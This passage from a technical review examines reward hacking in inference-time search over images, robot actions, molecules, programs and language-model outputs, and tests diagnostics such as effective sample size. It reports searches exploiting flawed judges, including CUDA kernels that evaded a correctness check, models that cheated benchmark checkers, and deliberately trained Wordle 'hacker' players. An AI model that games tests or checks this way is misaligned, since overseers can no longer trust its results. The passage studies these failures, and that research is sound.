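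With the Aesthetic Score as judge, 195 draws improved nothing in this table and made texture and position worse. Ma and colleagues found a similar effect with FLUX, where selecting for attractiveness among 64 draws lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58. Riise and colleagues show why with the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", for which the Aesthetic Score selected an attractive picture with no ring. The other judges selected pictures with both objects but badly drawn hands.

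ImageReward did well on everything except position, where it added only 0.01. LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, added 0.10, so the 195 pictures evidently included many with the objects in the right places, and ImageReward's scores barely distinguished them from the rest. This kind of weakness wastes the search but does little harm, because harm requires a judge whose scores run against what the user wants, as the Aesthetic Score's did for texture.

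ImageReward's lead over LLaVA-OneVision on colour, shape and texture is less certain. ImageReward is built on BLIP, the model that scores those three categories, so the two may make the same mistakes. The lead also nearly disappeared when ImageReward broke ties between pictures that LLaVA-OneVision rated equally. LLaVA-OneVision's selections then scored 0.84 on colour, 0.61 on shape and 0.75 on texture.

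Riise and colleagues also varied the number of draws on DrawBench. With the Aesthetic Score as the judge, CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.68 with 54 draws and only to 0.67 with 390, while the Aesthetic Score kept rising, from 6.92 to 7.19. Measured by CLIPScore, quality declined immediately but soon leveled off, without the early improvement seen in the language-model experiments.

### Evolutionary search over noise

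Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) tested two families of evolutionary methods in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*. These methods work with a population of starting noises, whereas local search follows one at a time.

A *genetic algorithm* generates a picture from each noise in the population and favours the high scorers as parents. It makes new noises by taking each number at random from one of two parents and then adding a small random change. An *evolution strategy* keeps a normal distribution over starting noises instead. It draws N noises $z_1,\dots,z_N$, gets the scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$ of the resulting pictures, and moves the centre $\mu$ of the distribution. In simplified form, the update is

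$$\mu\;\leftarrow\;\mu+\eta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)(z_i-\mu),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Noises with above-average scores pull the centre towards them, and the others push it away. The sum estimates the direction in which the expected score rises fastest, using only the scores.

Neither method uses the ratio $P/q$ that keeps an importance sampler's target fixed, so repeated rounds can move far from the base distribution. Jajal and colleagues try to preserve image quality by controlling the length of the noise vector. A vector of 16,384 standard normal numbers nearly always has a length close to 128, the square root of 16,384, and a diffusion model works poorly on noise of an unusual length. One version of their method therefore only rotates the starting noise, which leaves its length unchanged.

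However, noise with a normal length can still be abnormal. A vector of 16,384 ones also has a length of exactly 128, but no random draw would look like that. In one test, the judge scored each picture by the size of its JPEG file, and smaller was better. This simple black-box judge has an obvious flaw, since plain pictures compress better than detailed ones. Random search reached an average of 66.9 kilobytes per request, local search reached 53.3, and an evolution strategy called PGPE, restricted to rotations, reached 18.3. Many of PGPE's pictures were single-coloured or very simple and had nothing to do with the request.

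Jajal and colleagues discovered this by looking at the pictures. They measured success with the same four objectives they selected for (ImageReward, CLIP, file size, and HPSv2, another preference model), and did not report how selecting for one affected the others. With 15 rounds of 16 pictures each, a genetic algorithm called CoSyNE raised the average ImageReward of the best picture to 1.61, compared with 1.46 for local search and 1.41 for random search. These scores are not enough to tell whether the pictures were better. The population also lost most of its variety, so the final pictures for a request looked much alike.

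Local search beat random search here but lost to it in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. Best-of-n can make any given picture only so much likelier. A search that builds on earlier winners can exceed that limit, because small gains can accumulate over many rounds. Whether it gets further than best-of-n in practice depends on the generator and the settings. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025) extends the evolutionary approach to video.

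### Robot actions with a known error

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. Khattar and colleagues applied best-of-n to one such model, π0.5, on 60 simulated tasks, one of which is putting an apple on a plate. They repeated the selection throughout each task. The benchmark also has safety rules, such as avoiding obstacles and human hands.

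1. Draw N short sequences of movements from the model.
2. Predict the next five steps of each with a simulator.
3. Score each prediction, giving equal weight to safety and to progress on the task.
4. Carry out the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, then start again.

The experimenters gave the predicting simulator one of three errors:

- Position noise adds random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, to the predicted positions of objects.
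- Under-responsive dynamics make the simulated arm react too weakly to commands.
- Over-responsive dynamics make it react too strongly.

The simulator that carried out the movements had none of these errors. Rescoring a selected action in it gives a *clean score*, and the difference between the judge's score and the clean score is exactly the judge's error. A second image metric can't isolate the error this way, because when CLIPScore falls as the Aesthetic Score rises, either metric may be wrong, or the picture may actually have become more attractive and less faithful to the request.

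However, the error is artificial, and a real robot's judge may fail in other ways. *RoboMonkey* (2025) tested learned judges by drawing 64 actions in each of 1,000 recorded situations and measuring how far the selected action was from the recorded one. Selection with its own judge reduced this distance by 21% compared with taking the model's most likely action. Selection with an older judge, V-GPS, reduced it by only 6%, and exploited that judge's errors as more actions were drawn. But the recorded action may not have been the only good one.

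The simulated robot experiment showed the clearest signs of reward hacking under position noise. On the apple task, the predicted score rose as N went from 5 to 50, while the clean score of the same actions fell. On the frying-pan task, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196 and lowered the clean score from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed that task, although its success rate reached 100% with an error-free predictor. The scores are averaged over the situations the robot reached at each N, so part of the change may come from differences in those situations rather than from worse choices.

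The next table shows how whole episodes ended. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Predictor | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | No error | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 | Average of the three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human safety, level 2 | Over-responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
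| Obstacle avoidance, level 0 | Over-responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Under-responsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

On average, selection with a faulty predictor still helped, giving about half of the improvement in safe completion that an error-free predictor gave, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations. The large declines come from groups and tasks that the experimenters picked after seeing the results. Each task had only ten episodes per setting, so the drop from 50% to 10% on the soda can task is a drop from five successes to one. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, even if the task had been chosen in advance rather than picked from dozens.

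The human-safety result is better supported, since a larger set of runs gave a similar decline, from 77% to 64%. But the average predicted score also fell in both over-responsive groups, so neither group shows the typical pattern of a rising score and falling quality.

The number of *missed unsafe choices*, in which the predictor expects no violation but the selected action causes one, is better evidence of what goes wrong. On the 40 easier tasks, it rose from 17 to 50 with under-responsive dynamics and from 16 to 42 with over-responsive dynamics as the number of candidates grew. With position noise, it rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, even under a strict rule that rejects every action with a predicted violation. Part of this rise may have another cause, because the count for 5 candidates excludes 268 situations in which the rule rejected all of them.

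More candidates therefore make it easier to avoid dangers that the predictor can detect, but a stricter safety filter can't stop dangers that the predictor misses, as with the unsafe chatbot answers that Llama Guard didn't catch.

The experimenters also tried changing the relative weights of safety and progress, fitting them to clean scores. In the human-safety group with over-responsive dynamics, safe completion then rose from 80% to 86% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, instead of falling. Across all held-out tasks, the new weights helped slightly with over-responsive dynamics (52.3% to 53.9%) but hurt with under-responsive dynamics (54.2% to 48.8%). With position noise, the best weight for safety was zero, presumably because collision predictions are nearly useless when objects may be 10 centimetres from where the predictor places them. Fitting the weights also requires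 an error-free simulator, which an operator with a faulty judge usually doesn't have.

Soft best-of-n does not need clean scores. The robot study kept 75 candidates and tried four inverse temperatures, β, on its rescaled scores. The table shows the settings the study highlights for each error.

| Predictor error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
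|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Under-responsive (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The improvement is modest and probably overstated. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so differences of about 3 percentage points can easily be due to chance. The experimenters also chose the settings after seeing the results. An operator would have to choose β in advance, and no value was best for every error. At β = 0.5, selection was so close to random that most of its benefit disappeared.

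With both dynamics errors, soft selection completed the task safely more often than best-of-75 with the error-free predictor, which did so 49.8% of the time. This difference may also be due to chance. But the clean score, though exact, covers only the next five steps, and the action that looks best over those steps does not always get the whole task done.

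## Molecular design and program search

The robot study could replay each selected action in an error-free simulator. Chemists looking for new drugs have no such simulator, and making and testing thousands of candidate molecules would cost too much, so they train a model on past laboratory results and use it to judge the candidates. A common choice is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict whether a molecule will be active against a particular protein. The molecule's score is the share of trees that predict it will be active. Like other judges built on decision trees, a random forest provides no useful gradient.

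### Molecules and the split-data test

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, devised a way to look for reward hacking without a laboratory. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment. It was run separately on three public datasets of molecules labelled active or inactive against the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2.

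1. Split the molecules at random into two halves with the same share of active ones.
2. Train a random forest on the first half. This is the judge.
3. Train a second forest on the same half with a different random seed, and a third on the other half. These are the controls.
4. Search for molecules that the judge scores highly, and record the controls' scores for the same molecules.

The experiment used three search methods: a genetic algorithm that changes and combines molecules, a neural network that generates molecules as text and is repeatedly retrained on its best ones, and a swarm of points that moves through a numerical encoding of molecules.

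The judge's scores rose during the search, while the control classifiers' scores ended much lower and sometimes fell. Chemists usually treat such classifiers as interchangeable because they are about equally accurate on ordinary molecules. The generated molecules also resembled the judge's half of the data more than the other half. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited quirks specific to the judge's random forest and its training data. They suggested stopping the search once the control scores stop rising, but this requires holding back much of the labelled data, which makes the judge worse.

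Langevin and colleagues tested whether the classifiers agreed before any search. They held back a tenth of the molecules from all three forests and added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates. On these molecules, the judge and the control trained on other data already differed by about 0.3 at the highest scores. On EGFR, the judge's top molecules had scores between 0.5 and 0.6 from the judge but less than 0.2 from the control. The EGFR dataset has 842 molecules, of which only 40 are active, so each forest in the original design was trained on about 20 active ones.

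They then used the existing disagreement to predict the control scores. For each molecule in the search, they used the control scores of held-out molecules with a similar judge score to build a range that should contain 95% of control scores. The controls' actual averages never fell below this range. On EGFR and DRD2, the held-out molecules with the highest judge scores also resembled the judge's half of the data, so this bias also appeared without a search.

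However, this test is lenient. As the methods section describes it, the range covers individual molecules, so it is wide enough that an average can fall a long way without leaving it. The held-out set also provides no comparison for molecules that score above its maximum. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the search may still have exploited the judge.

Their second experiment, which is more informative, used two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and required at least three molecules in each final group of a tree, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise a single molecule. The gap between the judge and the controls nearly disappeared. They also started these searches from the held-out molecules instead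 of a random sample of a large database, which may explain part of the improvement.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Picking the top scorers from a fixed list is enough to produce overestimation, as with the noisy judge whose errors averaged zero. Langevin and colleagues show that this could explain the original gap. If it does, the remedy is a better classifier rather than a different search. But synthesising an overrated molecule wastes the same money whether the search or the classifier was at fault, and the controls do reveal that the molecule is overrated.

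Agreement between classifiers doesn't guarantee useful molecules either. On both new tasks, the neural network produced structures that no drug chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The controls still scored its molecules about as highly as the judge did. All three forests used the same chemical features and were trained on similar molecules, so they probably overrated the same structures. Recent reviews, including *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* and *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, still list exploitation of the scoring function as a risk.

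### A search that stays tied to its generator

Better classifiers need better data, which may not exist. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, restrain the search instead. They fit a generative model to the proteins on which the judge was trained, and this model is the base distribution $P$. The judge predicts a property, such as how brightly a protein fluoresces, along with its own uncertainty. This gives $a_t(x)$, the predicted chance that protein $x$ exceeds the threshold in round $t$. The target distribution is

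$$Q_t(x)=\frac{P(x)\,a_t(x)}{A_t},$$

where $A_t$ is the average of $a_t$ over the base. The method approaches this target by adaptive importance sampling, with a rising threshold as in the cross-entropy method. Each round sets the threshold at a high percentile of the current proteins' predicted values, but never lower than in the previous round. It then refits the proposal $q_t$, giving each protein the weight

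$$w_i=\frac{P(x_i)}{q_t(x_i)}\,a_t(x_i).$$

The ratio $P/q_t$ keeps the search close to the base. If, after several rounds, the proposal often produces protein A, which the base almost never would, and sometimes produces the more ordinary protein B, the ratio is smaller for A than for B.

| Protein | Base probability | Proposal probability | Ratio | Predicted chance of passing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
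| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0009 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.15 |

Without the ratio, each copy of A would count three times as much as a copy of B. The proposal also draws A five times as often, so A would have 15 times B's influence on the next refit. With the ratio, B has 33 times A's influence. A protein's expected influence is then proportional to $P(x)\,a_t(x)$, so being common in the proposal no longer increases it.

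The predicted chance can't exceed 1, so no protein is more than $1/A_t$ times as likely under the target as under the base. If one base protein in 1,000 passes, the limit is 1,000, the same as for best-of-1,000, and the KL divergence can't exceed 6.9 nats. But the threshold keeps rising, and when one in a million passes, the limit on the divergence is 13.8 nats. The threshold therefore limits how far the search can move from the base, and the ratio determines which high scorers it prefers within that limit.

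The ratio does not protect against errors on proteins the base already produces. The judge with one blind spot gave the top score to one output in 1,000. Once the threshold exceeds every other output's score, the target contains only flawed outputs.

Staying close to the base also has a drawback if the best designs are far from it. In *Design by adaptive sampling*, Brookes and Listgarten (2018) criticised rival methods for this kind of constraint and suggested that their own method did better because it had none. The 2019 paper recommends the 2018 method only where the judge is certain to be unbiased.

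Brookes and colleagues compared the two, along with six other methods, for designing brighter fluorescent proteins. They needed a true brightness for every possible protein, so they fitted a statistical model to real measurements and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained neural-network judges on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth and allowed each sampling method 10,000 proteins. The three methods with no tie to the base, including the 2018 one, found proteins with high scores but low true brightness. Conditioning by adaptive sampling achieved the highest true brightness, and its higher-scoring proteins were also brighter on average. This result held for three kinds of judge. However, the comparison used only three runs for each kind, and nobody made the proteins.

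### Retraining the judge as the search moves

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, adjust the judge rather than the search. ("Oracle" is their word for the judge.) A judge trained in the usual way is most accurate where its training examples are concentrated, and a search soon leaves that region. After each refit of the proposal, they therefore retrain the judge on its original examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the current candidates. The new parameters $\theta$ maximise

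$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_t(x_i)}{P(x_i)}\,\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the measured property of example $x_i$, and $p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to that measurement. The ratio is upside down compared with the one in the protein search, because here the examples come from the base and have to represent the proposal. The procedure requires no new measurements.

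The reason for retraining is a bound on the oracle gap, Fannjiang and Listgarten's term for the average difference, over current candidates, between the true chance of meeting the design goal and the judge's prediction of it. If the KL divergence between the true distribution of the property and the judge's predicted distribution averages at most $\varepsilon$ over the candidates, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. For example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 would guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. Retraining aims to reduce $\varepsilon$, but nobody can compute it without knowing the true distribution, so the bound does not certify any particular design.

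The main difficulty is the variance of the weights. As the proposal moves away, a few examples get most of the weight, and the judge is in effect learning from very little data. Suppose there are 17,015 examples, the target is the one in the protein search, and the judge's verdicts are a clear yes or no. The effective sample size is then about 170 when 1% of base outputs pass the threshold, and below 2 when one in 10,000 does. Fannjiang and Listgarten discuss four ways to deal with this:

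- Monitor the effective sample size, and don't retrain when it is too small.
- Limit how far the proposal can move, as conditioning by adaptive sampling does.
- Divide the weights by their sum, as in self-normalised importance sampling.
- Flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

With $\alpha=0.2$, an example with 100 times the weight of another counts only about 2.5 times as much. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the original judge and its errors unchanged, while setting it to 1 gives a judge fully adjusted to the candidates but with the noisiest weights.

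They tested the method by searching for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature, with the highest possible critical temperature. A tree-based model fitted to 21,263 real materials supplied the true values. They trained the judge, a group of three neural networks, on simulated materials modelled on the lower 80% of the dataset. They ran six search methods with and without retraining, ten times each. The table shows, in kelvins, the median true temperature of the fifth of candidates that the judge scored highest, and the judge's typical error on all candidates from the same round.

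| Search method | True value, fixed judge | True value, retrained with α = 0.2 | True value, retrained with α = 1 | Judge's error, fixed | Judge's error, retrained with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Design by adaptive sampling | 57.0 | 78.9 | 69.4 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 68.5 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
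| Feedback method | 49.2 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 | 59.5 | 148.3 | 29.4 |
| CMA-ES (an evolution strategy) | 42.1 | 50.2 | 45.1 | 27,493 | 9,500 |

Retraining with flattened weights improved the designs from all six methods, and always by more than retraining with full weights. With full weights, the small gain for CMA-ES could easily be due to chance. Fannjiang and Listgarten suspect that CMA-ES moves so far from the training data that its weights become too uneven.

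The CMA-ES row also shows how badly a judge can fail outside its training data. The judge's predictions were off by tens of thousands of kelvins, while the highest critical temperature in the dataset is about 138 kelvins. Retraining reduced the error by about two thirds, but the judge was still too inaccurate to be useful.

The designs sometimes improved without the judge becoming more accurate. For reward-weighted regression, the true values improved greatly, but the judge's error rose from 7.4 to 12.7, probably because the search had moved further from the training data. For design by adaptive sampling, the correlation between scores and true values stayed at 0.01. Retraining had led that search to a better region, but the judge still couldn't identify the best candidates there.

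These results are more systematic than the protein test, but the ground truth again comes from a model, and the training materials are simulated too. Retraining can't correct an error that none of the labelled examples reveals. In a simpler one-dimensional test, retraining helped most when the training data included a few examples near the best design, and did little when the examples were far from it or already covered it. Results were worse in a few runs, including some with very uneven weights.

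### Programs that exploit their own tests

In program search, a language model proposes changes to a program, another program (the evaluator) runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Because the evaluator runs each version, a version may be able to interfere with the test, whereas a molecule cannot alter the random forest that scores it.

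In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which searched in this way for faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) reported that the company claimed speeds up to 10–100 times those of PyTorch, a standard software library. An outside user examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus.

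Sakana AI confirmed the problem in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The search had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The search could also exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and said it had strengthened the evaluation and timing code and was revising its paper and results.

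A kernel that avoids the correctness check doesn't have to do the calculation, so it can appear faster than any correct kernel. The flaw therefore affects the top of the ranking, where selection is strongest. A 100-fold speed-up should have prompted a manual check of those kernels before anything else.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies program search to mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. For most problems, the evolved programs search for a solution instead of constructing one directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and the evaluator scores it by the best object it finds. The language model may write only thousands of programs in a run, but each program can try millions of objects.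 Selection is therefore much stronger than the number of programs suggests, and the evaluator can score objects that the language model would be unlikely to propose directly.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of evaluator, which they call the verifier, is critical to the system's performance and the quality of what it finds. In one of their introductory examples, the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four lines. A simple evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden loop. The best valid solution has 175 lines, and any additional line creates seven forbidden loops. If the penalty were only 0.1 per loop, adding a line would raise the score from 175 to 175.3, so the search would rank an invalid answer above the best valid one.

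A penalty of 1 per forbidden loop fixes this evaluator. Any invalid solution can be made valid by removing one line from each forbidden loop, which removes no more lines than the penalty subtracts, so no invalid solution can outscore the best valid one. Rejecting every invalid solution would also work, but AlphaEvolve does best when the score changes smoothly, and rejection gives no credit for being almost valid. An evaluator that guides a search well may therefore be easier to exploit than one that only accepts or rejects.

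A separate check on the final answer avoids this conflict. For the finite field Kakeya problem in geometry, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and a second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof that it was correct. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A flaw in the original evaluator can't affect a proof checked this way. Most engineering tasks have no equivalent check, because nobody has written down exactly what a good result would be.

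Neither case shows how often program search exploits its evaluator. Sakana AI's statement doesn't give the number of affected kernels, and a false speed-up of 5% would not get the scrutiny that extraordinary ones do. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) better indicates how common evaluator weaknesses are. In an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks from five AI agent benchmarks, leading models given only the task description could cheat the checker on 323 (16%).

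That figure counts vulnerable tasks. How often an ordinary search exploits them also depends on the length of the search. An evolutionary search needs to find a flaw only once, because it then builds new programs from the program that received the undeserved score.

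## Tests of effective sample size and proposal drift as warnings

In most of the experiments so far, researchers detected that a search had exploited its judge by checking the outputs independently, with an answer key, a second classifier or manual inspection. An operator would prefer a warning that needs no such check. Effective sample size and KL divergence from the base are the obvious candidates because they need no labels. Neither measures true quality, but they could still be useful if searches mostly exploit their judges after moving far from the base, or when a few outputs have most of the weight.

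### A search inside a language model

For each token it writes, a chatbot's inner layers produce a list of numbers, the pre-logit vector, which the output layer converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive importance sampling to these vectors. The method, AISP, adds normally distributed noise to each vector and then takes the token with the highest score, so the noise determines the answer to a given request. The search can therefore use a normal distribution as its proposal even though its outputs are text.

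1. Set the mean of the noise to zero at every position in the answer.
2. Draw 32 noise sequences around the current mean, generate an answer from each, and get the judge's scores.
3. Give each noise sequence a weight.
4. Replace the mean with the weighted average of the 32 sequences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 32 rounds, and return the highest-scoring of all 1,024 answers.

Let $u_t$ be the current mean at position $t$, $v_{i,t}$ the noise drawn for answer $i$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The weights and the new mean are

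$$w_i\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_i)}{T}-\frac{1-\alpha}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t\cdot v_{i,t}\right),\qquad u_t\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i w_i\,v_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With α = 0, the second term in the exponent contributes the ratio $P/q$ that keeps the target fixed, up to a constant that cancels. This term reduces the weight of noise that points in the direction the proposal has already moved. With α = 1, the term disappears and the weights depend only on the score. Values between 0 and 1 shift the mean of the base distribution to α times the current mean.

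Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024 on two collections of requests, SHP and HH-RLHF. They also asked GPT-4 which method's answer was better. The table shows the results with the reward model UltraRM as the judge.

| Requests | Chatbot | Score, best-of-1,024 | Score, AISP | GPT-4 prefers AISP | GPT-4 prefers best-of-1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Llama-3-8B | −2.38 | −1.39 | 51.3% | 42.0% |
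| SHP | Vicuna-7B | −1.78 | −1.46 | 35.3% | 34.3% |
| SHP | Gemma-3-4B | −3.43 | −2.39 | 53.0% | 41.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-3-8B | −2.62 | −2.45 | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | −3.08 | −2.86 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma-3-4B | −2.60 | −2.18 | 44.0% | 36.7% |

The score rose in all six cases. GPT-4 preferred AISP where the score rose a lot and had little or no preference where it rose slightly, so these results give no sign that the extra score was worthless. GPT-4's average margin of preference was similar with a second judge, Eurus. But each percentage comes from three sets of 100 comparisons, and a margin like the one for Llama on SHP would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. According to the instructions in the appendix, the AISP answer also always came first in the comparisons given to GPT-4, and language-model graders can be sensitive to order.

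The GPT-4 comparison also did not test either method against a single ordinary answer. If 1,024 draws already exceeded the judge's hacking threshold, AISP could beat best-of-1,024 and still be worse than no selection.

Tests with checkable answers were mildly encouraging. AISP got 67.5% of GSM8K's mathematics problems right, compared with 66.0% for best-of-1,024. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, AISP solved 41.4% and best-of-1,024 solved 34.1%. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests harm.

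### How far the search moved

One of Kanai and colleagues' two measures of drift was how often the noise changed the chatbot's top choice of token, given the same preceding text. It changed about 10% of tokens in the early rounds, and the rate rose as the search went on. They take this as a sign that the search preserves much of the chatbot's normal behaviour. However, the measure is weak because a single changed token can change the direction of the rest of the answer, and every later token still counts as unchanged if the chatbot would have chosen it given the text before it.

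The KL divergence gives a different impression. They estimated it on 100 SHP requests for several settings.

| Temperature | α | KL divergence from the chatbot (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 140.9 | −2.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.9999 | 90.6 | −2.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.9999 | 19.3 | −2.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.98 | −3.37 |

Best-of-1,024 can't move more than 5.9 nats from the distribution it samples. The second row, which uses the settings of the main experiment with Llama on SHP, is at 90.6 nats. At that distance, an audit of ordinary answers no longer provides useful evidence about the judge.

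The first three rows have almost the same score, but their KL divergences differ by a factor of seven. The third row's lower KL divergence is a reason to prefer it that the score alone would not reveal, since a search that drifts less for the same score relies less on the judge's ratings of unfamiliar answers. Kanai and colleagues did not compare answer quality across these settings, so it is unclear whether the extra drift did any harm.

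### Why these weights would miss the drift

The main experiments used the settings that scored highest in a search on ten training requests. In all 12 combinations of chatbot, judge and dataset, the chosen α was at least 0.999, which leaves at most a thousandth of the correction towards the base. The search covered only α values of 0.99 and above, but in a separate test with values down to 0.5, the final score tended to rise with α.

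To see how this affects the effective sample size, suppose again that each output is one number from a standard normal distribution and that the judge's score equals that number. At an inverse temperature of 1, the correct tilt moves the mean to 1. The table shows the mean after 32 rounds, with large pools and a proposal of constant width.

| α | Mean after 32 rounds | KL divergence from the base (nats) | Effective sample size in round 32, per 1,000 samples |
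|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 47 | 999 |
| 0.99 | 27.5 | 378 | 585 |
| 0.999 | 31.5 | 496 | 391 |
| 1 | 32 | 512 | 368 |

In round 1, before the proposal has moved, the effective sample size is 368 for every α, and it never falls below that, however far the search goes. With α = 0.9 it looks nearly perfect at the end because the search has settled, although almost ten standard deviations from the base. The weights in Kanai and colleagues' experiments would miss the drift in the same way, but this is an inference from the formula, since they report no effective sample sizes.

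Restoring the full correction (α = 0) wouldn't produce a useful warning either. Llama-3-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so the noise for a 128-token answer has about 524,000. Suppose one answer gets nearly all the weight in round 1 and its noise becomes the new mean. The correction then gives the log weights in round 2 a standard deviation of about 720, while one extra point from the judge adds only 3.3 to a log weight at a temperature of 0.3. A single answer would get all the weight almost regardless of its score, and the effective sample size would be close to 1 from then on, whether the judge is good or bad. At α = 0.999 the standard deviation is only about 0.7, which may be why tuning for score favoured such high values.

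Most of this movement in the noise has no effect on the text. An importance weight computed over the noise therefore exaggerates how far the answers have moved, and the KL divergence between distributions over text is the more meaningful measure.

### Wordle players that exploit their score

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests more directly whether effective sample size can identify hacking. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret five-letter word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The players were versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and chose from a list of 156 words.

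The judge gave points for coloured tiles, with more for yellow than for green. True quality was a grade that rewarded solving the puzzle in fewer turns. Good players usually got a high score from this judge, but a player could also raise its score by collecting yellow tiles and delaying the solution.

All seven initial attempts to produce such a player with reinforcement learning failed, although one model collected tiles for a while during training. The post's author then wrote a script that played this way and trained models to imitate it. The subtlest of the resulting hackers, HL5, solved 64.5% of its puzzles, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. But it took more turns, so its true quality fell from 0.245 to 0.207, while its score rose from 0.390 to 0.527.

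The test used 2,000 games logged by a faithful model, which had learned to solve puzzles without the flawed judge, to make estimates about another player. Each game's weight is the probability that the other player would make the same guesses, divided by the probability that the faithful model would. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the 2,000 games, measures how well the logs cover the other player's behaviour. Under a rule set in advance, any estimate with a fraction below 0.05 was not to be trusted.

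Another measure, the *floor share*, is the fraction of the other player's guesses that the faithful model would hardly ever make on its own. The logging policy picked a word at random 15% of the time, so every word had a chance of at least about 0.15/156, or 0.1%. A guess counts toward the floor share if its chance was about this minimum.

| Player | Judge's score | True quality | Effective sample size (fraction) | Floor share |
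|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign variant of the faithful model | About the same | About the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on a flawed score, but not hacking | About the same | About the same | 0.48 | 2% |
| Degraded player | Lower | Lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Best benign improver | Higher | Higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| Hacker later reclassified as harmless | Higher | About the same | 0.00 | 12% |
| HL5, a hacker that solves more puzzles | Higher | Lower | 0.00 | 15% |
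| Mild hacker | Higher | Lower | 0.00 | 16% |
| Severe hacker | Higher | Lower | 0.00 | 15% |

All three confirmed hackers had an effective sample size of 0.00. The best benign improver also fell below the threshold, at 0.03, although its true quality had roughly doubled. The degraded player passed at 0.12, even though its true quality fell by about a third. A low effective sample size here meant that the player had changed a lot, for better or worse.

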